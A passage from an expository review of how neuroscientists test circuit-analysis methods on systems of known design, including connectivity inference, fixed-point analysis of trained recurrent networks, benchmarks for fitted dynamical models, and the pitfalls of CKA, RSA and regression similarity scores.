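Reproducing the rhythm is weaker evidence of correct wiring, because different wirings can produce much the same behaviour. Gerhard and colleagues removed the PY-to-PD connection from their model, and the rhythm continued. After fitting the model to the picrotoxin data, they removed all but two connections and still got a rhythm like the real one.

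### Looking at fast correlations

Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, proved that a broad class of nonlinear networks, including spiking networks, obeys almost the same covariance formula as the linear network. Their version replaces *W* with the effective connectivity *V*, which combines the strength and speed of each synapse with the receiving neuron's responsiveness. It applies to each frequency of the activity separately.

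The separation by frequency helps to distinguish direct connections from indirect ones. Synapses and neurons smooth the signals that pass through them, so rapid fluctuations shrink at every step. If one step passes a tenth of a fluctuation, two steps pass only a hundredth. An indirect path takes at least two steps. A hidden neuron that drives both recorded neurons also needs two connections to make them correlate. At high enough frequencies, the direct connections therefore dominate:

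*C*ᵢⱼ ≈ *V*ᵢⱼ*C*ⱼⱼ + *C*ᵢᵢ*V*ⱼᵢ*

Here *C*ᵢⱼ measures how neurons *i* and *j* vary together at a given frequency, *C*ᵢᵢ and *C*ⱼⱼ measure each neuron's own fluctuations, and the star denotes the complex conjugate, which reverses the timing. The equation contains two unknown connections, one in each direction. Timing separates them, because *V*ᵢⱼ can affect neuron *i* only after neuron *j* has fired.

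Wakhloo and Mizera tested the method on a simulated network of 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, using recordings from only 200 of the 1,000 neurons. The estimated strengths correlated with the true ones at 0.86 for connections from excitatory neurons and 0.99 for those from inhibitory neurons. The inhibitory connections were about four times as strong in this simulation, which probably made them easier to measure.

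This is an impressive answer to the problem of hidden neurons, but the simulated network satisfied the theory's assumptions. The theory requires steady activity without large collective changes, so it may not apply to circuits like Das and Fiete's ring when the feedback is strong. The recording also lasted 5.6 hours, and a living brain is unlikely to stay in one state for that long.

Other researchers train neural networks to find the connections. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference*, assume that each unit changes according to

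d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *F*(*x*ᵢ) + Σⱼ *A*ⱼᵢ*G*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

where *F* describes what a unit does by itself, *G* describes the effect of one unit on another, and *A*ⱼᵢ shows whether unit *j* affects unit *i*. Their method, NOGI, learns all three from the recordings by predicting future activity, with a penalty for each connection so that it keeps only the useful ones. It works in continuous time because a model that jumps from one observation to the next can mistake an indirect effect for a direct one.

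Sun and colleagues tested NOGI on simulated springs, oscillators, genes and neurons. In networks of 100 units, its precision scores ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. Partial correlation, the basis of the winning method in the 2014 challenge, scored between 0.06 and 0.14. On 27 of the Oxford brain-scan simulations, NOGI had an average precision score of 0.90 and a ranking score of 0.96.

The brain-scan result is probably the more informative one. In the other simulations, units affected one another in pairs, as the equation assumes, and the method had data from every unit. Even there, a rival method had a higher precision score than NOGI on one network of ten neurons (0.94 against 0.71).

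### From wiring to activity

Neuroscientists now have complete wiring diagrams for some small nervous systems and parts of larger ones, so it has become practical to ask the reverse question of how well they can predict activity from known connections.

The 6502's netlist is enough to work out how the chip behaves, but a connectome leaves out how each neuron responds to its inputs. Suppose two neurons excite each other through connections of strength 0.5, and each neuron multiplies its input by a gain. With a gain of 1, activity halves each time it passes between them and soon disappears. With a gain of 2, it continues indefinitely, so the wiring diagram alone doesn't determine whether the circuit can store a memory.

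Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem with pairs of simulated networks. The teacher network represents the brain. The student network has the same connections but starts with different gains and other properties of individual neurons. They adjusted these properties until the student reproduced the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest. Two of the teachers had wiring based on real fruit fly circuits, one that controls movement in larvae and one that tracks the direction of the adult fly's head.

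In a talk on *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran explains that a connectome often fails to determine a network's dynamics, even when the network performs a specific task. But when the student network also had recordings from a small number of neurons, it could predict the activity of the rest well above chance, while a student with the same recordings but no connectome could not.

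The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it), not on the number of neurons. For instance, if the activity of 1,000 neurons is always a mixture of three known patterns, recordings from three well-chosen neurons can be enough to work out the mixture, and therefore the activity of the other 997. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory also estimates which neurons an experimenter should record first.

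Knowing what a circuit does can take the place of recording its activity. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a model with the measured connections of 64 types of cell in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. The researchers did not know the properties of the individual neurons and synapses, so they estimated them by training the model to detect visual motion. The model's predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies. They also found that this strategy is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in brains. The strategy also requires knowing the circuit's task, which is much easier to identify for a motion detector than for most of the brain.

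## Recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks

Researchers who simulate a circuit to test a method usually design the wiring themselves, so they tend to make it easy to describe. Neuroscientists can get a test system that is harder to describe by training a recurrent neural network (RNN), a network whose units feed back on one another, on a task they also give to animals.

Investigators can inspect every unit, weight and input in a recurrent neural network (RNN), as in other trained networks, but nobody wrote its solution to the task. An RNN that can report a signal two seconds after it ended must have kept some trace of it, and the people who trained the network don't know in advance what form that trace takes.

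### Finding the states where a network stands still

Many researchers analyse RNNs with a method from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. They write the network as

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −*x*ᵢ + Σₖ *J*ᵢₖ*r*ₖ + Σₖ *B*ᵢₖ*u*ₖ

where *x*ᵢ is the state of unit *i*, *r*ₖ = tanh(*x*ₖ) is the firing rate of unit *k*, *J*ᵢₖ is the weight of the connection from unit *k* to unit *i*, and the last sum adds the outside inputs *u*. The term −*x*ᵢ makes a unit's activity fade when nothing drives it. Together, the right-hand sides for all the units form a function *F*(*x*), which gives the direction and speed in which the whole network's state is moving.

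In a network of 1,000 units, nobody can evaluate *F* at every possible state. Sussillo and Barak therefore look for fixed points, which are states in which the network stays once it is exactly there. Near a fixed point, the network behaves almost like a linear system, which is easy to analyse.

1. Define *q*(*x*) = ½|*F*(*x*)|², which is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. Starting from a state that the network visited while doing its task, a computer adjusts *x* to make *q* as small as possible. It repeats this from many starting states.
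2. At each fixed point, calculate how a small change in each unit's state would affect the speed of every other unit. The resulting table, called the Jacobian, has the entries −*δ*ᵢⱼ + *J*ᵢⱼ*r*′ⱼ, where *δ*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise, and *r*′ⱼ is the slope of the tanh curve for unit *j*.
3. Find the eigenvalues of this table. Each one describes what happens to a small push in a particular direction. The push dies away if the eigenvalue is negative, grows if it is positive and persists if it is zero. A pair of complex eigenvalues means that the state spirals.

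A single unit that excites itself with a weight of 2 shows how this works:

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + 2 tanh(*x*)

The speed is zero at *x* = −1.92, 0 and 1.92. The eigenvalue is −0.83 at the two outer points and 1 at the middle one, so the unit settles at one of the outer points and can remember one bit. If a pulse of input pushes it from −1.92 to just above 0, it continues to 1.92 without further input, but if the pulse leaves it just below 0, it returns to −1.92.

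In a larger network, the boundary between two memories often contains a saddle, a fixed point that is unstable in one or a few directions and stable in all the others. It resembles a mountain pass, where the ground rises on two sides and falls away on the other two. Running the network finds only stable fixed points, because the state moves away from a saddle, but minimising *q* finds both kinds.

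### Eight memories in a thousand units

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, which have eight possible combinations. Each of the network's three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and each of its three outputs had to show the sign of the latest pulse on the corresponding input and ignore the other two.

The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits, and they lay roughly at the corners of a cube. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction each. The last two each had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

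The task required the network to distinguish eight memories, but not to store them as fixed points, so Sussillo and Barak tested this account. They gave the network a pulse that would normally flip one bit, and varied its size from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the network's state passed closer and closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the new memory, as expected if the saddle marks the boundary between the two memories.

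The trained network had 16 saddles, with more than one between some pairs of memories. Someone designing a three-bit memory by hand would probably have used 12, one on each edge of the cube.

Searching only for exact fixed points can miss how a network stores a memory. Sussillo and Barak also trained a network of 100 units to report the average of the last two pulses it had received, so it had to remember two numbers that could take any value. A perfect solution would have a plane of fixed points. The trained network had only two fixed points, but it also had a sheet of slow points, where *q* was tiny but not zero, and these held the memory. The network's state drifted along the sheet over hundreds of seconds, but processing a new pulse took only about 30 seconds, so the drift hardly mattered.

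### Choosing by colour or by motion

Valerio Mante and colleagues popularised this approach in 2013 with a study of monkeys. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving, coloured dots, and a cue indicated whether they should judge the direction or the colour. *Task-Related Synaptic Changes Localized to Small Neuronal Population* describes how the researchers compared activity in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex with activity in an RNN. The prefrontal cells responded to both features, so it was unclear how the monkeys ignored the one they weren't supposed to judge.

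Fixed-point analysis of the RNN suggested an answer. In each context the network had an approximate line attractor, a row of stable or nearly stable states, and its position along the line recorded the evidence so far. A model with three variables shows the principle:

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* + *bz*

d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + motion

d*z*/d*t* = −*z* + colour

Here *x* is the position on the line, *y* responds to motion and *z* responds to colour. A brief pulse of motion that raises *y* to 1 moves *x* by a total of *a* as *y* fades back to zero. A similar pulse of colour moves *x* by *b*. Suppose the cue sets *a* to 1 and *b* to 0 when motion matters, and does the opposite when colour matters. Then *y* and *z* respond in the same way in both contexts, but only the relevant one has a lasting effect on the decision.

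Mante and colleagues' RNN used the same weights in both contexts. The cue moved the network's activity to a different region, where the linear approximation was different, and this had the same effect as changing *a* and *b*.

However, other mechanisms can solve the task. In the three-variable model, *a* and *b* could both stay at 1 while the cue changed the inputs. When motion matters, each pulse of colour could still raise *z* to 1 but also lower *x* by 1. As *z* faded, it would raise *x* by 1, so the colour would have no lasting effect. An experimenter who recorded only *y* and *z* could not tell the two versions apart.

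Real recordings may also be consistent with more than one mechanism. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models to the responses of monkeys' prefrontal cells during context-dependent choice. In one model the context changed the recurrent dynamics, and in another it slightly changed the inputs. The two models performed equally well, so the mechanism could not be identified from these data.

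Different animals may also use different mechanisms to solve the same task. Marino Pagan and colleagues reported in 2025 that rats trained to make context-dependent choices differed in how they selected the relevant evidence, although all performed the task well. A trained RNN therefore provides a possible mechanism for an animal's behaviour, but investigators still need evidence that a particular animal uses it.

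### Similar dynamics, different geometry

An RNN's solution might also depend on arbitrary choices about how to build the network. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues tested this in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and a version of Mante and colleagues' task. The networks used four architectures, which update their units by different rules, and two activation functions, which convert a unit's input into its output. They also varied in the number of units, the penalty on large weights and the random starting weights.

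They used fixed points to compare the networks' dynamics. For the three-bit memory task, they started each network near each of its fixed points 100 times and recorded where it ended up. This gave a map of which fixed points lead to which others. The maps were very similar across architectures.

The researchers also compared the geometry of the networks' activity with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). This method keeps the strongest patterns of activity in each of two networks, finds the weighted combinations of those patterns that correlate best between the networks, and averages the correlations. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and activation function, even though they performed the same task.

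SVCCA can miss a similarity because it allows only linear transformations. Suppose two networks store a number *x* between −1 and 1, one as *x* and the other as *x*³. Either stored value is enough to recover the number exactly, but if all values of *x* are equally common, the correlation between *x* and *x*³ is only about 0.92.

SVCCA scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the task. Some untrained networks scored as more similar to trained networks than trained networks with different activation functions were to each other. A high score therefore doesn't show that two networks solve a task in the same way, or even that both can solve it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same clustering with another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Neuroscientists use such measures to compare artificial networks with brains, so the result casts doubt on some of those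 comparisons.

The dynamics also differed somewhat between networks. The maps could be compared only between networks with the same number of fixed points, so for the memory task the researchers discarded those with an unusual number, fewer than 10 per cent of the total. Discarding them made the remaining networks look more alike. On the context-dependent task, the arrangement of fixed points varied with the activation function. The simplest architecture accumulated evidence along a single direction, while the others used many.

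### How many solutions a task allows

*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports several tasks on which networks built and trained with the same settings learned qualitatively different solutions. The solutions fell into a few classes, and the networks' activity during ordinary trials partly predicted the class. This is encouraging for experimenters, who can record such activity in animals.

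In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what affects how much solutions vary between networks trained on the same task. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and compared them at three levels. To compare behaviour, they tested the networks with trials or delays twice as long as in training and measured how much the errors varied between networks. To compare the weights of two networks, they first reordered the units to match as closely as possible, because the numbering of units is arbitrary.

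To compare dynamics, they used dynamical similarity analysis. It fits a linear rule, *A*, that predicts each network's next state from a description of its recent activity, and then measures the distance between two rules after the best possible rotation or reflection *C*:

*d* = min ‖*A*₁ − *CA*₂*C*⁻¹‖

| Change | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike |
| Training that changes internal features more | More alike | Less alike |
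| More units | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties that restrict the weights' structure | More alike | More alike |

Fewer kinds of dynamics can solve a harder task. In one of the tasks, the network had to output which of two pulses was larger. When Huang and colleagues also required it to output the size of the difference, the dynamics became more similar across networks and new line attractors appeared. The weights became less similar, perhaps because the weights that solve a harder task lie further apart.

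*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) objects that two of these measures capture only how spread out the solutions are. In biology, degeneracy means that different structures can do the same job but have different effects in other conditions. Only the longer trials test for such differences. The objection to calling this spread degeneracy is fair, but the spread still matters to anyone who wants to generalise from one trained network to others.

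*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found that networks trained on the same task with the same objective developed several internal structures, though some features appeared in most of them. An analysis method may therefore give different answers for two such networks, and both may be correct. The paper recommends training many networks independently to separate robust features from those that arise by chance in a single run.

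### Attractors that the circuit lacks

In all these studies, the researchers applied fixed-point analysis to the equations of the network they wanted to understand. Neuroscientists don't have the brain's equations, so they often train an RNN to reproduce recordings from an animal and then analyse the RNN. The analysis may describe the RNN correctly, but the RNN may work differently from the brain.

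Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested this practice on two known circuits that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, which holds the total by sustaining its own activity. The other was a feedforward chain, in which each stage passes activity to the next without sustaining it, so the chain remembers an input only for as long as the activity takes to travel along it.

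Qian and colleagues recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five internal variables. The models reproduced the recordings very well, but they made both circuits appear to be line attractors, and the chain was not one.

They used a score from earlier brain studies, log₂(*τ*₁/*τ*₂), where *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ are the longest and second-longest decay times of activity in the fitted model. Researchers had taken a score above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both models scored more than 6, so their slowest-fading activity lasted over 64 times as long as the next slowest.

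The error arises because a neuron's activity can change slowly for two reasons. The neuron may sustain its own activity, or it may receive slow signals from other neurons. If the experimenter has not recorded those other neurons, a model of the recorded ones can reproduce the slow changes only by making the recorded neurons sustain their own activity.

The simplest case is a chain in which every unit passes its activity to the next with a weight of 1 and also receives its own random noise. An investigator records only the last unit and fits

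d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *ax* + noise

The true value of *a* is 0, because the unit has no connection to itself. But with unlimited data, the estimate equals the covariance of the last two units divided by the variance of the last one, and this ratio grows with the length of the chain.

| Units in the chain | Estimated *a* | Apparent time for activity to fade (true value = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
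| 2 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11 |

If *a* reached 1, activity would never fade and the unit would be a perfect attractor. Qian and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. When the investigator records a fixed number of units at the end of a chain, the model gets most connections right but adds a false self-connection to the recorded unit next to the hidden ones. The strength of this self-connection approaches 1 as the hidden part of the chain grows.

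Recording for longer doesn't help, just as it doesn't with the hidden common inputs described earlier. Other fitting methods didn't help either. Qian and colleagues tried four on nonlinear networks, and all four produced attractors or repeating cycles that the true network lacked. The problem persisted when they gave the model extra units to represent the unrecorded neurons. The student networks in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's study did better with partial recordings, but they had the teacher network's complete wiring diagram.

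The mistakes were mostly false positives. The fitted models recovered real line attractors well, but they also contained line attractors when the original circuits had none. Finding one in a model fitted to brain data is therefore weak evidence that the brain has one. Researchers also tend to prefer the model with the fewest internal variables that fits the data. This makes the problem worse because a small model cannot contain a long chain.

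Qian and colleagues think the obvious way to tell a true line attractor from a chain is to disturb the neurons directly. If an experimenter pushes a line attractor along its line, the change should persist, whereas in a chain it should travel to the end and disappear. They don't know how precisely the experimenter would have to target the neurons.

### A benchmark for fitted models

Versteeg, McCart and colleagues aimed to make such tests routine with *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025). They published the finished version in October 2026 as *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*. It contains RNNs trained on five tasks, including the three-bit memory, a set of 15 cognitive tasks and the control of a simulated arm. A simulator converts each network's activity into artificial spikes. Researchers fit their own models to the spikes and compare those models with the original network.

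Versteeg and colleagues score a fitted model on three criteria. Reconstruction measures how well the model predicts the neurons' true firing rates. Simplicity measures how much of the model's internal activity can be predicted from the true network's. If much of it can't be, the model has features that the network lacks. Input accuracy measures how well the model infers outside inputs when it isn't given them.

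Fitting 35 models, with between 2 and 64 internal variables, to the three-bit memory network showed why reproducing firing rates is not enough. The smallest models reproduced the rates poorly. The largest reproduced them well but contained features that the true network lacks. Models with 8 to 16 variables came closest to the true network in their stability, meaning how fast nearby states move together or apart.

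In a more worrying example, a network stores a memory in the timing of its rhythm relative to an outside rhythm (phase coding). The fitted models instead suggested rate coding, in which average firing rates carry the memory. As the models grew, their reconstruction score rose from 0.68 to 0.77, while their simplicity score fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The model with the best fit was one of the most misleading. Both kinds of coding can solve working-memory tasks, so an investigator could not have rejected rate coding as implausible.

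When a circuit's inputs are unknown, a model can also confuse their effects with those of the circuit itself. A neuron that stays active for a second after a brief signal may belong to a circuit that remembers the signal, or it may be receiving an input that lasts a second. Versteeg and colleagues fitted models that had to infer the inputs to the three-bit memory. Some reproduced the network's activity almost perfectly but had no fixed points at the corners of the cube, because their inferred inputs carried the memory. Only models with accurately inferred inputs had the right fixed points.

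Even giving a model the correct inputs can make it look better than it is. On the arm task, the researchers supplied the true inputs, which changed constantly as the arm moved. A linear model that had failed on the three-bit memory task seemed to do well here, because much of the structure in the activity came directly from the inputs.

Some of the benchmark's scores can be estimated on real recordings, without ground truth. Researchers can estimate reconstruction by testing how well a model predicts neurons that it did not receive as input, and simplicity by checking whether the model's predicted firing rates are enough to recover its internal activity. Both estimates agreed closely with the ground-truth scores on the three-bit memory. But Versteeg and colleagues have no such estimate for input accuracy, and neuroscientists rarely know all the inputs to a brain area.

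These results apply most directly to brains that resemble the test networks. The networks in the benchmark don't produce spikes, and the simulator assumes a simple relationship between the network's internal activity and each neuron's firing rate. Versteeg and colleagues encourage researchers to build more test sets that match their own recordings.

### One black box for another

Critics argue that studying a trained network replaces one black box with another. If nobody knows how the network solves its task, it seems a poor choice for testing whether a method can find the solution.

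The complaint doesn't apply to every kind of test. Qian and colleagues designed their circuits, so they knew the mechanism. Versteeg and colleagues didn't need a complete explanation of their trained networks because they could compare a fitted model's activity, inputs and fixed points with those of the original network.

It is stronger when the aim is to find the algorithm. Lindsay still considers this ignorance an advantage, because researchers who test methods only on mechanisms they understand may develop methods that find only familiar mechanisms.

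Lindsay proposes testing an analysis with further experiments on the network instead of against a known answer. For example, an analysis of a network trained to recognise handwritten digits in noisy images might separate the activity patterns related to the digit from those related to the noise. If the separation is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. Lindsay would give the lowest grade to an analysis that produces nothing interpretable, a higher grade to one that suggests a specific experiment, and the highest to one whose prediction is confirmed by the experiment. To avoid reporting only the successes, researchers would choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every result.

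Sussillo and Barak's experiment with pulses of different sizes meets this standard. But several explanations can make the same correct prediction. Both versions of the three-variable model of context-dependent choice, for example, correctly predict that irrelevant colour has no lasting effect on the decision. To find where the selection happens in a trained network, an investigator can combine the inputs from one context with the recurrent dynamics from the other. If the network then ignores whatever was irrelevant in one of the two contexts, the selection happens in whichever part came from that context, the inputs or the dynamics.

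## Comparing models with a target whose design is known

Many neuroscientists use a network that engineers trained for an ordinary purpose, such as naming the objects in photographs, instead of fitting one to the brain's dynamics. They show the same images to the network and to an animal, then measure how well the network's internal activity predicts or resembles recordings of the animal's brain activity. Public benchmarks such as Brain-Score rank networks this way, and researchers often take a high rank as evidence that a network shares the brain's design. For example, one group argued that the visual system relies on recurrent connections, partly because recurrent networks predicted its activity better.

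Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this inference by putting an artificial network in the brain's place.

### Three ways to score a resemblance

Linear regression predicts each neuron's response *y* from a weighted sum of the activities *x* in one layer of the model:

*y* ≈ *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₚ*x*ₚ

The researcher fits the weights *b* on some of the images, then correlates the predictions with the neuron's responses to the rest. The layer's score is usually the median correlation across all recorded neurons.

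Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without predicting the activity of individual neurons. The researcher measures how much each system's activity differs between every pair of images, then correlates the two systems' lists of differences. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), for instance, calculates each difference as 1 minus the correlation between the activity patterns the two images produce. Two systems get a high score if both respond similarly to a cat and a dog and differently to a car, even if their units have nothing else in common.

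Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related to RSA:

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

*X* and *Y* are tables of the two systems' activity, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, shifted so that every column averages zero. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator grows with the covariance between units in one system and units in the other. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1, and identical activity gives 1.

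### A network in place of the brain

Han and colleagues first scored a range of networks against recordings from four visual areas of the monkey brain. In three of the areas, networks with very different designs got almost the same regression score, with a standard deviation of less than 0.03. In the other, the first visual area (V1), networks with known properties of V1 built in did clearly better. Either the networks were equally good models of the three areas where scores were similar, or the score didn't measure the differences between them.

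To find out which, the researchers replaced the recordings with the activity of a known network, using each of six candidates in turn as the target. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. CORnet-S is recurrent. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, in which each patch of the image can use information from any other, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 mixes information between patches in a different way. The correct candidate was usually a copy of the target's design trained from different random starting weights.

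These conditions were much easier than in a real experiment. The right design was always among the candidates, the activity contained no noise, and the researchers sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. Regression still identified the wrong design for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In some cases CORnet-S was the closest match to ResNet18, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 has recurrent connections.

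CKA always ranked the right design first, though some wrong ones came close. The margin grew when the researchers used every unit in the target layer. Photographs and pictures of synthetic objects separated the designs better than the texture and noise images that Brain-Score uses for the early visual areas. Part of this difference may be due to the number of images, since there were only 135 of texture and noise and at least 3,000 in each of the other sets.

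No candidate model matches a brain in every detail, so researchers usually ask a broader question, such as whether the brain works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. Han and colleagues tested this kind of comparison with 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, excluding the target's exact design. The table shows how many target layers showed no statistically significant difference between the two classes.

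| Target | Layers included | No clear difference with CKA | No clear difference with regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 24 | 7 | 1 |

Scores also varied a lot within each class, so a researcher who compared one convolutional network with one transformer could easily have got the wrong answer.

AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet with different starting weights. If even a model with the right design scores no higher than that, current models may already score near the maximum without sharing the brain's design, and better models may not score noticeably higher.

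### Simple features dominate the activity

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) gives a reason why scores can miss part of a computation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a small network to answer two unrelated questions about a list of binary digits. The easy question was whether one particular digit was a 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly, including on new examples.

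The two answers are equally important to the task and depend on the same layer of units, just before the output. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer's activity, and the hard feature only about 5 per cent.

A simplified network with two units shows how this affects the scores. The first unit signals the easy feature and has a variance of 10. The second signals the hard feature and has a variance of 1. The features are independent. Now compare this full network with one that has only the easy unit and another that has only the hard unit:

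CKA(full, easy only) = 10² / (√(10² + 1²) × 10) ≈ 0.995

CKA(full, hard only) = 1² / (√(10² + 1²) × 1) ≈ 0.10

Each of the smaller networks does exactly half of what the full network does, but one looks almost identical to it and the other looks almost unrelated. Regression has the same problem because the easy unit accounts for 10/11 (91 per cent) of the full network's variance.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity varies most, would be just as misleading. The first component here is the easy unit, so an investigator who kept only that component would retain 91 per cent of the variance but lose the hard feature completely. Similarly, when Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of one trained network, it still answered the easy question perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better.

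RSA gave equally odd results on the trained networks. Networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one. Sometimes, networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features.

This also casts doubt on the noise ceiling, a common standard for judging a model's score. Researchers often estimate the ceiling from how well one animal's brain predicts another's, and consider a model that reaches it to be as good as the data allow. But if the networks trained on hard features took the place of the animals, a network that computed only easy features could exceed the ceiling without performing any of the tasks those networks were trained on.

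Two causes explain most of the imbalance. Networks learn easy features first, and the features they learn first tend to take up more of the activity. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. Networks can also compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. To tell whether exactly one of two digits is a 1, for example, a network can check for "at least one but not both", or check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". Different networks can therefore reach the same answer through different patterns of activity.

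Some image classifiers represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although colour was easier to learn, so a researcher can't correct for this bias by assuming that simple features always dominate. It is also uncertain whether brains have the same bias. If they do, a model could explain most of the variance in a recording and still miss the most interesting computations.

The large signals do affect the network's answers, however. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed a network's activity along the direction for one feature, its answer about that feature flipped and its other answer stayed the same. This worked for both features, and the hard one needed a smaller push. The variance shows how large a signal is, but not how much the network depends on it.

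Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break another network's activity into a large set of simpler features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activity, so the autoencoders may capture large signals and miss small ones that matter.

### Noise that scores like a brain

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) asked how high a model's similarity score can go when its activity lacks the information an animal needs for its task. They started with random numbers in place of a model's activity and repeatedly adjusted them to increase their similarity to recordings from monkeys. During this process, they tested how well a simple classifier could read the task's variables from the numbers.

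One set of recordings came from monkeys doing a colour-or-motion task like the one Mante and colleagues used. The artificial data reached CKA scores close to 1, but a classifier was worse at identifying which feature the monkey was supposed to judge from these data than from the real recordings. The same happened with regression scores computed without held-out data, and with some versions that did use held-out data.

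Cloos and colleagues traced the problem in CKA to a formula. If noise of equal variance replaces one component *k* of the activity, the score becomes approximately

CKA ≈ (sum of *λ*ᵢ² over all components except *k*) / (sum of *λ*ᵢ² over all components)

where *λ*ᵢ is the variance of component *i*. Squaring makes small components almost irrelevant. Replacing the hard unit in the two-unit network with noise gives 100/101, or 0.99.

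Angular Procrustes rotates one set of activity to match the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining angle. It is more sensitive to small components, giving the full network and the easy-only network a similarity of 0.81 instead of 0.995. But no single threshold works for it either. The artificial data contained most of the task information at a score of about 0.5 on one set of recordings, but only above 0.8 on another.

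These results show that a high score doesn't establish that a model contains the relevant information. A researcher can check for that information directly with a classifier. The results don't show that existing high scores are meaningless, because nobody builds models of the brain by adjusting noise to raise a score.

Low scores can mislead too. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four neurons that represent a direction. Each neuron responds most to its preferred direction, and its response falls to zero 90 degrees away. If the preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a stimulus at 0 degrees activates only the first neuron, and a stimulus at 90 degrees activates only the second. The two patterns don't overlap, so their similarity is 0.

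If all four preferences rotate by 45 degrees, each of the two stimuli activates two neurons at 0.71 of their maximum, and one neuron responds to both stimuli. The similarity is then 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. Another circuit could read the direction perfectly from either the original or the rotated set of neurons. The two sets are therefore equally useful for any task that treats all directions alike, but they would differ under RSA.

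*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) partly defends similarity scores. In its experiments, networks almost always functioned alike when their representational similarity was close enough to 1, although many networks with low similarity also functioned alike. The threshold depends on the measure, as the CKA score of 0.995 shows.

### Which measures find the right model

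Some recent studies have tested the measures under more realistic conditions. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used a task in which people see three photographs and choose the odd one out. Researchers can predict these choices from how similar a network's responses to the photographs are, and they can predict them better if they first fit a linear transformation that reweights and mixes the network's units.

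Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices. They then used each network in turn to generate artificial choices that were as variable as people's, and compared how well all 20 predicted them. If the method worked, the network that had generated the choices would predict them best.

With a few thousand training trials, the right network won less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. With 100,000 trials, which is more typical of an experiment, it won less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it won less than 80 per cent of the time. The errors were systematic. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, often won on choices that other networks had generated. Such a network could top a ranking because it is easy to adapt to any data, not because it resembles people.

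Avitan and Golan found that restricting the transformation made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting human choices. They caution that this trade-off may be more or less severe for recordings of neurons.

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) argue that the trade-off is avoidable. They propose comparing a model with a brain using the strictest kind of mapping that still accurately predicts one animal's brain activity from another's. To look for this kind of mapping, they trained the same network from different random starting points and treated the resulting networks as a population of artificial "animals".

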